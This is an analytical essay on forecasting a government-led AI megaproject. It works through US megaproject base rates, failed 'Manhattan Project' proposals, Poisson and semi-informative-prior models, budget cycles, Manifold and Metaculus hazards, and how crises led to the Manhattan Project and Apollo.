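| 1961–1982 | None | Gemini spacecraft (1961), F-111 (1962), A-7 (1964), F-14 (1968) and F-15 (1969) combat aircraft, Space Shuttle (1972), Peacekeeper missile (1978), B-2 bomber (1979) |
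| 1983–2004 | None | F-22 fighter (1991), International Space Station (1998) |
| 2005–2026 | None | B-21 bomber (2015) |

The strict rule gives four launches in 89 years, or 4.5% a year. The loose rule gives 18, or 20% a year. Counting from the first success inflates both rates, which would be about 3% and 14% if the count started in 1901.

All four of the strict cases began by 1960, and no programme has met the criteria in the 66 years since. The A-7 came closest, at about 0.09% of GDP a year. The Peacekeeper reached about 0.08%, and the Space Shuttle about half as much. This is much stronger evidence of decline than the earlier study's chart. The two findings are compatible, because governments could keep controlling a steady share of new inventions while no longer launching programmes that absorb a noticeable part of the economy.

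The loose count also falls steeply, but part of that fall is probably due to omissions from the list. The aerospace entries leave out the Strategic Defense Initiative and the F-35 fighter, which would both meet the loose rule but not the strict one. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down missiles, cost about $30 billion over the following decade. The United States expects the F-35 to cost about $16 billion a year over 60 years. Including both would bring the loose total to 20 and double the count for 1983–2004.

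Some of the cases could also be excluded. The B-21's listed cost of $97 billion comes from a 2018 congressional estimate, while the manufacturer put development alone at well below $25.1 billion, which would be too little to qualify. The F-14 and F-15 barely qualify. The B-29 is questionable because its $3 billion cost, which exceeded the Manhattan Project's, covered thousands of aircraft as well as a new design. Without the B-29, the strict rate would be three launches in 89 years.

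Berg and Ho use a higher threshold, the peak share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached. Only those two programmes clearly reached that level, so the rate under this definition would be around 2% a year. Nicholas Carlini's question uses a threshold of $10 billion, which is about 0.03% of GDP today. About 35 of the federal programmes in the count would have passed that share of GDP at the time, or one every two and a half years.

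A forecaster has to match the rule to the question. The 20% from the loose rule would be far too high for the Metaculus question, which compares the project to Manhattan and Apollo, and 2% would be far too low for Carlini's.

These rates also cover large programmes of any kind. If half of all future megaprojects were for AI, a strict launch rate of 4.5% would become 2.2% for an AI project. We can't estimate that share from history, because none of the programmes in the table was an AI project. The share could reasonably be high, since American officials are currently worried about AI.

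### Calls for a Manhattan Project that led nowhere

Lists of launched programmes leave out the proposals that governments ignored, so a forecaster who relies on them may overestimate how often calls from influential people work. Influential people called for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but the energy debates of the past fifty years suggest that such calls do not usually succeed.

In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was meant to end US dependence on foreign energy by 1980. Knowledge Problem's *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project* takes its title from how he promised to pursue the project. Nixon's approval rating had fallen from about 67% that January to around 25%, so a bold announcement carried little political risk and might have helped him.

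Before he became president, Jimmy Carter complained that misleading statements about the project had merely lulled Americans while foreign oil rose from 25% of their petroleum in 1973 to about 40%, according to a text in the American Presidency Project archive. Carter was attacking a rival party, and official statistics put the 1973 share nearer 35%, but imports did rise, moving the country away from the goal Nixon had set.

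Calls for a Manhattan Project for energy came back whenever energy was expensive. During George W. Bush's presidency, the Institute for Policy Innovation's *A War on Energy Again* argued that a president serious about energy independence would need to propose a new Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. It noted that Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York, had already called for one to develop fusion power. In 2008 Senator Lamar Alexander proposed his own version in *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and conceded that it was "not a new idea". The version published by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, names John McCain and Barack Obama among those who had made similar calls. Obama soon became president, but the United States still didn't launch a Manhattan Project for energy.

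The proposals did lead Congress to fund energy research, but through a long series of ordinary research budgets. Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares that spending with the two earlier programmes. In 2008 dollars, federal energy research since the oil shocks had cost about $118 billion, more than Apollo's $98 billion. But Congress had spread the money over 35 years, and even at its peak it was only about 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share.

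Stine thought the analogy had limited use for energy policy. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one customer, the government, and one clear test of success. New energy technology has to compete in a market against cheaper fuels while also protecting the environment and diversifying supply, and those goals can conflict. The economist Peter Grossman made a related criticism in a book on the failures of American energy policy. The analogy fits AI better if a government wants one system for military use, because it would then be its own customer, as it was for the bomb. If it wants AI to make the whole economy more productive, it would face the problem Stine described.

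Washington has called for Manhattan Projects on many problems besides energy. Erwin, in *Energy policy needed ASAP, don't call it Manhattan Project*, observed that such calls had "almost become mandatory" there for problems nobody knew how to fix. Generals wanted a Manhattan Project against roadside bombs in Iraq, and lawmakers wanted one to speed up deliveries of armoured trucks. Congressional committees wanted one for cancer, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted one to protect computer networks.

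Two of those calls got results. The Pentagon gave a new organisation more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011 to counter roadside bombs, and spent over $40 billion on armoured trucks. Both efforts would pass the loose rule because each total is more than 0.1% of a year's GDP, but they would fail the strict one because neither averaged 0.1% a year. Roadside bombs were killing American troops, which was not true of the problems with cyberspace or petrol prices.

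Nobody has a complete list of proposals, so we can't calculate what share of them succeeded. The four programmes that passed the strict rule would be 20% of twenty serious proposals, or 4% of a hundred. The total also depends on what counts as a proposal. Nixon, Koch, Alexander, McCain and Obama could count as five failed proposals or as one that failed repeatedly over 35 years. Counting only proposals from someone with official standing would exclude Koch, who had left office in 1989, and an advisory commission such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission would be a borderline case.

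Searching for the phrase "Manhattan Project" also makes the record look worse than it is, because programmes that governments launch get their own names and the phrase is now used mainly for proposals that went no further. Few people remember Apollo as a Manhattan Project for the Moon, although Alexander did describe it as a kind of Manhattan Project. A fair count would have to include the unglamorous memos that led to the Polaris missile and the Space Shuttle.

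The share of proposals that lead to a launch is probably low, but it is hard to say much more without a count of all proposals. A forecaster who knew this history should therefore have raised the probability of a launch only slightly when the commission recommended an AGI project in November 2024. The project had still not launched two years later, which makes a launch slightly less likely, but two years is too short to count the proposal as a failure.

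### Choosing between reference classes

An AI project belongs to many reference classes, including megaprojects, dual-use technologies and past AI development, which has been mostly private. The completion share is 78% in one of these three classes, 57% in another and 23% in the third. Someone who expects the government to take charge can cite megaprojects, and someone who doesn't can cite past AI development, without either of them miscalculating.

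The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that everything has countless properties, that each property defines a different class, and that the frequency of an event can differ from one class to the next. Narrowing the class to very similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because it may leave too few cases to estimate a frequency. For example, "secret wartime programmes to build a decisive new weapon before a rival does" sounds a lot like what some people expect from an AI project, but that class might contain only one case in American history.

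One way to narrow the choice of reference class is to use only properties that correlate with the outcome. The philosopher James Franklin proposed a test of this kind, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney cited him when they chose their classes. Cost probably qualifies, since governments controlled more of the expensive innovations in the earlier study. But the test requires data, and the datasets here are too small to show whether most of the interesting properties qualify.

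Weighting several classes is more useful than choosing one. One simple way is to average the shares directly, without the regression. A forecaster who puts half of the weight on past AI and divides the rest equally among the other four classes gets 41%, while one who puts half on megaprojects instead gets 62%. Their estimates differ by 21 percentage points, compared with 55 between the two classes themselves. The choice of weights also makes it clear that they disagree about whether an AI project's cost matters more than its industry.

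Choosing the weights takes judgement, so people can pick them to get the answer they want, just as they could pick a class. The computer probably appears in more than one class and therefore counts more than once. A class that nobody compiled gets a weight of zero. One missing class is technologies that private companies were already spending heavily to build when the government had to decide. Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend nearly Apollo's share of GDP on AI hardware anyway, whereas no company was planning to pay for a Moon landing. This missing class would probably have a low state-led share, and it deserves a lot of weight for AI.

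All five of the workshop's classes measure the share of projects completed, so no weighted average of them gives the chance of a launch. Averaging the strict and loose launch rates would be equally wrong, because they count different events.

Averaging launch rates from different periods makes sense if they are counted under the same rule. The United States launched four strict megaprojects in the 23 years from 1938 to 1960, or 17% a year, and has launched none since. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that the coming years will resemble the earlier period, and otherwise expects no launches, should start from 1.7% a year for a megaproject of any kind. At a 50% chance, the starting point is 8.7% a year.

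## From a base rate to a date

Four launches in 89 years is a rate, but forecasting questions are usually about the chance of an event by a certain date. The simplest way to convert the rate into that chance is to assume that a launch is equally likely every year, whatever happened the year before. Governments don't behave like this, but the assumption is useful because it shows what the base rate implies before a forecaster adds anything she knows about the present.

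### The same chance every year

Suppose launches happen at an average rate of λ a year. Divide the next *t* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of a launch in any one interval is close to λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without a launch is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ*t*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one launch is therefore

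*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

Under the strict rule, which counts programmes averaging at least 0.1% of GDP a year, there were four American launches in 89 years, so λ is 0.045. The formula then gives a 20% chance of another launch within five years and 36% within ten, and the chance reaches 50% after about 15 years. Multiplying the rate by the number of years works only for short periods. At the loose rule's rate of 18 launches in 89 years, multiplying gives an impossible probability of just over 100% after five years, while the formula gives 64%.

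In this model, the chance of a launch in the next five years is 20% whether the last one was a year ago or 66 years ago.

### Allowing for an uncertain rate

Nobody knows the true value of λ, and four launches are not enough to pin it down. The usual remedy is to give every possible rate some weight, see how well each one fits the record, and average the forecasts. If a record of *T* years contains *k* launches, the fit of a given rate is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λ*T*). For the starting weights, many statisticians use the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√λ and suits people who have little other information. Multiplying the two and averaging the chance of no launch over all rates gives

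*P* = 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(*k* + ½).

The extra ½ comes from the prior and acts like half a launch added to the record. It keeps the forecast above zero even if the record contains no launches.

For a five-year forecast based on an 80-year record with two past launches, the formula gives a probability of 1 − (80/85)^2.5, or 14%. With eight past launches it gives 40%. Using the observed rates directly, without allowing for uncertainty, gives 12% and 39%. Allowing for uncertainty therefore changes the forecast by one or two points, much less than the 26-point difference from counting a different class of programmes.

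The single figures are also very uncertain. With two launches, a 90% interval for the true rate corresponds to a five-year chance of 4% to 29%. With eight, the range is 24% to 58%.

The same formula can turn the American launch counts into five-year forecasts. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that half of all future programmes will be for AI.

| What counts as a launch | Launches, 1938–2026 | Any programme within five years | An AI programme within five years |
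|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spending like the Manhattan Project or Apollo | 2 | 13% | 7% |
| Averages 0.1% of GDP a year | 4 | 22% | 12% |
| Total cost of 0.1% of one year's GDP | 18 | 64% | 40% |
| Total cost equivalent to $10 billion today | About 35 | 86% | 63% |

The same history and formula can therefore give a forecast of 7% or 63% for "a big government AI project by the end of 2031", depending on what "big" means.

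The formula can also fail badly. At the end of 1960, the strict record had four launches in 23 years. Applied then, the formula would have given a 59% chance of another launch by the end of 1965 and a 99.8% chance of one by the end of 2026. None came, so the 22% in the table is probably too high if the fall in launches after 1960 was permanent.

A forecaster might give a 50% chance that launches have returned to their 1938–1960 rate, about 17% a year, and otherwise expect none. Her five-year chance is 58% if the old rate has returned and zero if it hasn't, so her forecast should be 29%. Putting her average rate of 8.7% into the first formula would give 35%, which is too high.

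If five years then pass without a launch, she should lower her confidence in the return from 50% to about 30%, and her average rate from 8.7% to 5.1%. Anyone who saw only her published forecasts would think she expected the hazard to fall over time, even though it is constant in both of her scenarios.

### When to start counting

The United States has never launched an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so *k* is zero for that event. The formula still gives an estimate, but that estimate depends almost entirely on when the count begins.

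If we start counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field, 70 years have passed without a project, and the chance of one in the next two years is 1 − (70/72)^½, or about 1%. If we start in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a project to Congress, only two years have passed, and the chance is 1 − (2/4)^½, or 29%.

Neither starting date is clearly wrong. Governments could have funded a giant AI project at any time since 1956, but for most of that period hardly anyone was asking them to, so those years are weak evidence of what they would do now. Starting at the commission's report gives too little history. One week after the report came out, the same formula would have given a 90% chance of a project within two years, and those two years have now passed without one.

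A different prior gives different numbers but has the same problem. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* compared its approach to an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott reasoned that if a process has lasted *T* years when someone observes it at a random moment, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance that a wait ends within the next two years is therefore 50% if it has already lasted two years, and 3% if it has lasted 70. This holds only if the moment is random, but people tend to ask about a national AI project just after someone has proposed one.

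### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) takes on a similar problem when it estimates when AGI will be developed. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* failures and no successes. Treating each year since 1956 as an attempt gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036.

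Davidson thought this was too high because, in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. A forecaster could have known even then that ambitious research almost never works that quickly.

His alternative lets the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Davidson estimates from several reference classes.
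- The number of virtual successes sets how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start time is the date from which failures count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, a certain amount of research or a certain increase in computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, *n* trials have failed, and *v* is the number of virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). For example, suppose the chance starts at 1 in 100 and 50 yearly trials fail. The chance falls to 1 in 150 with one virtual success, 1 in 105 with ten, and 1 in 600 with a tenth of one. Davidson prefers values of *v* between a half and one, and the Jeffreys prior corresponds to a half.

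For AGI, Davidson's central choice was to treat each year as a trial, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, which gave a 4% chance by 2036. Defining trials by research effort raised the central estimate to 8%, and defining them by computing power raised it to 15%. After weighting these versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. These figures are more than five years old, and the method deliberately ignored how close AI systems already were to AGI.

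A forecaster can use the same method for a government project. Half the strict launch rate is about 2.2% a year, or 1 in 45, which is a reasonable first-trial probability for an AI megaproject. With one virtual success, the start date matters much less than before:

| Start of the count | Years without a project | Two-year chance, Jeffreys prior | Two-year chance, starting from 1 in 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
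| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Metaculus question, July 2020 | 6 | 13% | 3.8% |
| Commission's report, November 2024 | 2 | 29% | 4.2% |

A short record without a project no longer produces a high forecast, because the first-trial probability already reflects most of the scepticism. But the forecast now depends on that probability. Counting from the commission's report, a first-trial probability of 1 in 10 gives a 15% chance over two years, and 1 in 300 gives 0.7%. Davidson found the same for AGI, where the first-trial probability had more influence than any other input.

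Some critics reject that number altogether. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams and says that its conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the method useless, seeing no clear-cut "first trial" in AI research, let alone one with a sensible probability that could inform all later ones.

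The objection is weaker for government projects than for AGI, because a government makes separate decisions. Each budget either includes an AI project or doesn't. The starting point is still a problem, because nobody can say which budget was the first in which an AI project had a serious chance.

Davidson also admitted that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success very unlikely. After a few decades, the two approaches gave yearly chances within a factor of two of each other. He took this as a sign that his choice of inputs mattered more than the assumption of a constant chance, though he didn't think the argument was conclusive.

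He had to relax the assumption when he tried counting from 5000 BC. Treating each ancient year like a modern one cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, which is implausibly low because nobody in ancient Egypt could have built a computer. He therefore weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the almost 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials.

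The same correction can be applied to government projects. If each year before July 2020 counts as a tenth of a year, because so few officials were thinking about AI, the 70 years since Dartmouth count as about 13. The Jeffreys formula then gives a 7% chance of a commitment within two years. The weight of a tenth is a guess, because nobody has measured how seriously officials considered such a project in each year.

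A more important weakness here is that Davidson's method spreads probability fairly evenly over trials, so a forecaster can't use it to express a belief that the event will probably fall in one particular period. Forecasters often have good reasons for such a belief about government decisions.

### Budgets, elections and five-year plans

Governments make many of their large spending decisions on a schedule. To allow for this, a forecaster can combine a low background rate *b* with a separate chance *p* at each scheduled decision:

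*P* = 1 − exp(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Suppose a country presents its budget every November, and a forecaster gives each budget a 6% chance of launching an AI project, on top of a background rate of 1% a year. The chance of a launch is then 6.9% over a full year, but only 0.5% over six months without a budget and 6.5% over six months with one. A question that closes at the end of October should therefore get a much lower probability than one that closes at the end of November.

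The schedule also affects how much a forecaster should infer from the lack of an announcement. Suppose the same forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the government is planning a project, and an 80% chance that a planned project would appear in the next budget. If the budget comes out without one, she should lower her 20% estimate to about 5%. Six months without an announcement in the middle of the year should hardly change the 20%.

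Canada is a useful test because its government is spending heavily on AI and recently changed its budget calendar. *Modernizing Canada's Budgeting Approach* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced a move to autumn budgets with an update each spring, partly so that construction projects could start without delay. The budget of 4 November 2025 proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, according to Mondaq's *Federal Budget 2025 Commentary*. In the next budget, on 5 November 2026, the government promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

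Announcements seem to cluster around budgets, although several of the largest decisions came at other times. The spring update between budgets contained little new for the technology industry, according to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*. But Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest budget, dates the national AI strategy and its initial C$2.7 billion to June 2026. The government had promised the strategy for the end of 2025 and repeatedly postponed it. The guide also lists an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere among the measures the government had announced before the budget.

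The scheduled decisions were also less final than they looked. After the budget, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in BetaKit's *Q&A* that the government hadn't decided exactly how to finance the 500 megawatts. It might buy computing capacity and resell it, or give guarantees to the companies that build it. BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* lists the measure without a price. Nothing in the budget resembles a Manhattan Project for AI, so a forecaster who had expected one in Canada should now think it less likely.

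A government can fund a project long before it signs a contract. In April 2026, Canada invited applications to build a national AI supercomputer with money from its 2024 and 2025 budgets, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). The first of those budgets was released in April 2024, so two years passed before anyone could apply. If the question requires a contract or actual spending, a forecaster should add a similar delay to the date they expect for the budget decision.

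The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the 1970s. It usually passes a stopgap law first, as it did this autumn. Stopgaps normally forbid agencies to start new programmes, so the chance of a newly funded project is close to zero while one is in force, unless Congress writes in an exception. The chance rises again when Congress negotiates the full-year bills, which could be in December or the following spring.

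The past record doesn't suggest that new presidents are especially likely to launch something big in their first year. Of the 18 American programmes that pass the loose rule, only two (the Gemini spacecraft in 1961 and the F-15 fighter in 1969) began in a year when a presidential term started. An even spread over the four-year cycle would put four or five in such years. The shortfall could easily be chance, and most of the 18 were weapons that the armed forces had been planning for some time. Still, these dates don't justify a higher hazard for 2029 merely because a new term begins that January.

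**The European Union** sets spending limits for seven years at a time. The current budget ends in 2027, and the next is meant to cover 2028 to 2034. All the member governments must agree to it, and the European Parliament must consent. The hazard for a very large project funded by the EU itself should therefore be relatively high during the negotiations and lower for several years afterwards. It doesn't fall to zero, because the governments and Parliament can reopen the budget, as they did in 2007, the first year of an earlier seven-year budget, to rescue the Galileo satellite navigation system after its private backers failed to agree on a contract.

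**China** plans in five-year periods and sometimes for longer. In February 2006 its government published a science plan through 2020 with 16 megaprojects, including large passenger aircraft, advanced nuclear reactors, and crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration. The aircraft project is a good example of a scheduled launch, since the state founded a company in 2008 to build the planes, but China's leaders had already approved crewed spaceflight in 1992. Counting all 16 as launches in 2006 would therefore greatly overstate the number of projects the plan started.

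China published a new set of 15 national science megaprojects in 2016, in time for that year's five-year plan, and added AI to the list in 2017, between plans. It then funded the AI work through calls for separate research proposals, so the result looks more like the Genesis Mission's grants than the Manhattan Project.

In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership set out its priorities for 2026 to 2030. It called for advances in basic AI research, more computing power and data, the use of AI throughout the economy, and extraordinary measures to develop critical technologies such as advanced chips. But it did not name a project to build AGI. The next plan is due in 2031. A forecaster who expects China to announce such a project in a five-year plan should therefore put less probability on the years before then, but not much less, given the addition in 2017.

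### The hazards behind published forecasts

Manifold has a small market on Nicholas Carlini's question about a $10 billion project in the United States or China. Older copies of the market show how its prices and the corresponding hazards changed. The second number in each cell is the hazard.

| | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2028 | By 2029 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, 5 traders | 34% / 34% | 49% / 23% | 54% / 10% | 60% / 13% | 75% / 38% |
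| Second copy, 7 traders | 34% / 34% | 48% / 21% | 59% / 21% | 70% / 27% | 77% / 23% |
| April 2026, 7 traders | 8% / 8% | 42% / 37% | 59% / 29% | 70% / 27% | 77% / 23% |

In Manifold's first copy, the hazard falls from 34% to 10% and then climbs to 38%. That pattern has no obvious political cause, and five people trading small amounts of play money could easily have produced it by accident. The prices look smoother in the second copy, after two more people had traded.

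The high hazard of 37% for the second interval in the latest copy probably arose because traders didn't correct the later prices. They cut the first probability from 34% to 8% but left the last three unchanged. If they had only learned that an early project was unlikely, the later probabilities should have fallen too. Keeping the second copy's hazards for the later years would have put the chance by 2030 at 68% instead of 77%.

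It's unclear which year the 37% belongs to. The jump falls in 2026 if "by 2026" means before the year begins, and in 2027 if it means before the year ends. The market closes in 2031, which suggests the later year.

The market's hazard averages about 29% a year over the last four intervals. The United States has had about one programme of that relative size every two and a half years, so nearly nine in ten such programmes would have to be for AI for the United States alone to account for the 29%. The question also covers China and would count a nationalised laboratory, so the figure isn't absurd, but the traders clearly expected far more government interest in AI than in any earlier technology.

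The Metaculus question has more forecasters and covers a harder event, a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI. Its median date has moved surprisingly little in two years. The last column shows the constant yearly chance that would produce each median date.

| Date | Members | Median | Years away | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 71 | 19 May 2028 | 3.4 | 19% |
| 30 October 2025 | 89 | 22 November 2027 | 2.1 | 29% |
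| 26 October 2026 | 91 | 19 February 2028 | 1.3 | 41% |

An undated copy of Anthony's question had a median date of April 2029. It is probably older than the other copies because it had 70 members. It may be from before or after the commission's November 2024 report, so we can't use it to tell whether the report changed the forecast. In Anthony's October 2025 copy, the median date was almost a year and a half earlier.

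The implied yearly chance more than doubled between the first and last rows. When the median stays near the same date, the implied yearly chance rises as that date approaches, even if everyone stops paying attention. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus members had become much more confident that a project was close. The median and the number of members in Metaculus's copy of October 2026 were the same as three months earlier.

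The members had also given a 25% chance that a project would begin before 10 July 2026. If none had begun by then, a forecaster can remove that 25% and scale up the remaining probability. The new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 62.5%. That date falls somewhere in 2030, more than two years after the published median. The yearly chance drops from 41% to about 17%, slightly below its December 2024 level.

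Even 17% is roughly eight times the 2.2% a year from halving the strict launch rate. Part of the gap may come from members who would accept a much smaller project than Apollo. The rest has to come from evidence that launch counts don't include, such as the recent speed of AI progress and the political attention to it.

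## Whether a crisis forces the decision

Many people who expect a government AI project think something frightening will trigger it, but the precedents they cite only partly fit. If they are right, forecasters should put most of their effort into estimating the chance of a shock. They trace the Manhattan Project to the Second World War and Apollo to a Soviet triumph in space. However, President Roosevelt approved an all-out research effort on the bomb two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and American engineers had been working on Apollo's rocket engines for more than two years before Yuri Gagarin went into space.

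### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan District

On 2 August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Einstein told Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it now controlled.

| Date | What happened |
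|---|---|
| October 1939 | The economist Alexander Sachs delivers the letter, and Roosevelt sets up an Advisory Committee on Uranium |
| February 1940 | The committee releases $6,000 for experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi |
| March 1940 | Two refugee physicists in Britain calculate that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235 |
| June 1940 | France falls. Roosevelt creates a defence research committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush, who takes over the uranium work |
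| July 1941 | A British committee concludes that a bomb is feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943 |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush briefs Roosevelt, who approves a full effort to find out whether a bomb will work and what it will cost |
| 6–7 December 1941 | Bush's group reorganises the research on the 6th. Japan attacks Pearl Harbor on the 7th |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, which the Army will build |
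| 13 August 1942 | The Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* dates the full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb to December 1941. That makes it look like a response to Pearl Harbor, but the scientists met the day before the attack. Their meeting couldn't commit the government to building a bomb, because Roosevelt had reserved that decision for himself in October. The full commitment, with money, authority and someone in charge, came between June and September 1942, about three years after Einstein's letter.

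Much was ready before the United States entered the war. Physicists understood fission, Bush had an organisation and direct access to the president, and the British had done the most important calculation. Their report seems to have influenced Bush more than any event did. The war in Europe had made officials willing to listen, and after Pearl Harbor cost almost stopped being an objection. The Army could also build faster than any laboratory could. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by a serving general and a researcher at the think tank, recalls that Groves's engineers built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years.

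Someone watching only for a sudden shock would have had trouble forecasting this decision. By October 1941 the emergency had lasted two years, and the decisive news was a secret technical report.

### Six weeks in 1961

Apollo looks much more like a response to a crisis. In July 1960 NASA announced the name Apollo for a spacecraft that might one day fly around the Moon. That December President Eisenhower saw estimates of $26 billion to $38 billion for a landing and refused to pay for one. In February 1961 a NASA committee reported that a landing was feasible within the decade. President Kennedy met the agency's leaders in March, gave them more money for rockets and put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft.

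Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Five days later, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and were quickly defeated. On 20 April Kennedy sent Vice President Johnson a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon, a Moon landing or any other space programme that promised dramatic results. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, favoured a landing because it needed a rocket far larger than either country had, which would cancel much of the Soviet lead.

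Alan Shepard became the first American in space on 5 May. Three days later NASA and the Pentagon jointly recommended to Kennedy that the US go to the Moon, and he announced the goal to Congress on 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight. Congress raised NASA's budget for the next fiscal year by more than two-thirds.

The shocks of April 1961 made a Moon landing more valuable to Kennedy, though no cheaper or easier. He had turned down part of the same programme three weeks before Gagarin flew. NASA, the engine contracts and the feasibility study were already in place, so he could choose from a list of options. Nobody can say how much of his change of mind was due to Gagarin's flight and how much to the Bay of Pigs, since both happened within the same nine days.

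### A shock without a Moon programme

The Soviet Union had already surprised the United States with Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The rival was the same and the alarm was probably as great as in 1961, but Eisenhower started nothing on Apollo's scale. He set up NASA and a military research agency, and signed a law that put about $1 billion into education. He thought national prestige was a poor reason to spend tens of billions, and in 1957 the United States had no civilian space agency to propose a landing and no large rocket under construction.

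Sputnik had not produced a giant programme by 1960, but it led to the creation of NASA, which let Kennedy move so quickly after Gagarin's flight in 1961. A modest response to one crisis can therefore make a large response to a later crisis easier, even if it reduces the pressure for a large programme at the time.

The oil embargo of 1973 also led to no programme on that scale.

### Two theories of timing

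The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. It describes three streams that usually run separately. Officials notice problems, specialists develop solutions (often years before anyone wants them), and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or an election lets someone join the three, and it usually closes soon. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans had a problem but no ready solution or willing president. They had all three by May 1961, when Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon.

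Under Kingdon's theory, forecasters can look before any crisis for a specific proposal with a price and an agency to run it, an advocate who can reach the president, and changes in who controls the White House and the congressional committees. Suppose that in a given year the chance of an alarming problem is 50%, of a ready proposal 40%, and of favourable politics 30%. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 6%. If an alarming problem makes the other two more likely, the chance of all three could be as high as 30%, so the links between them can matter more than the estimate for any one of them.

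In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policy hardly changes for long periods. They described these periods, and the abrupt changes that interrupt them, as punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology. They argued that a small group of officials and interested companies often controls an issue and keeps its public image favourable. In their account, policy changes quickly when that image worsens and opponents get the issue in front of a different committee, court or level of government. The image of American nuclear power, one of their main cases, had started to worsen years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

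On this account, a forecaster should watch the tone of news coverage, the number of hearings and which committees hold them. The theory also applies to budgets. Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues found that far more yearly changes in government spending are tiny, and far more are enormous, than a bell curve with the same spread would predict. Genesis would need a 25-fold increase to match the Manhattan Project, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary years would give that a chance of almost zero, which is too low. A better forecast puts most of the probability on little change and a few per cent on a very large increase.

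Neither theory has much of a record of predicting specific decisions. Researchers have mostly used Kingdon's to explain decisions after they happened, and once a law has passed, it is easy to find a policy window that fits. Kingdon himself left room for chance. The budget pattern has done better, because it also appeared in data from several other countries, but it is a prediction about thousands of budget lines together. Baumgartner and Jones accepted that it can't be used to predict which line will jump, or when.

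### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's case for a government AI project is close to a forecast of a policy window, although he doesn't use the term. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI's capabilities become visible through frightening demonstrations, such as helping novices make biological weapons or "autonomously hacking critical systems".
- Officials come to see AI as a decisive military technology and its development as a security emergency.
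- Private laboratories can't protect their work from foreign spies, control such powerful systems safely or provide a legitimate chain of command.
- Therefore a government project is under way by "late 26/27/28".

He compares the process to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid-19 until, within a few weeks, the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The comparison shows how fast Congress can spend, though much of that money went to support households and businesses. In September 2021 the White House proposed a programme of about $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic and said it should be treated as seriously as Apollo, but Congress never provided most of the money.

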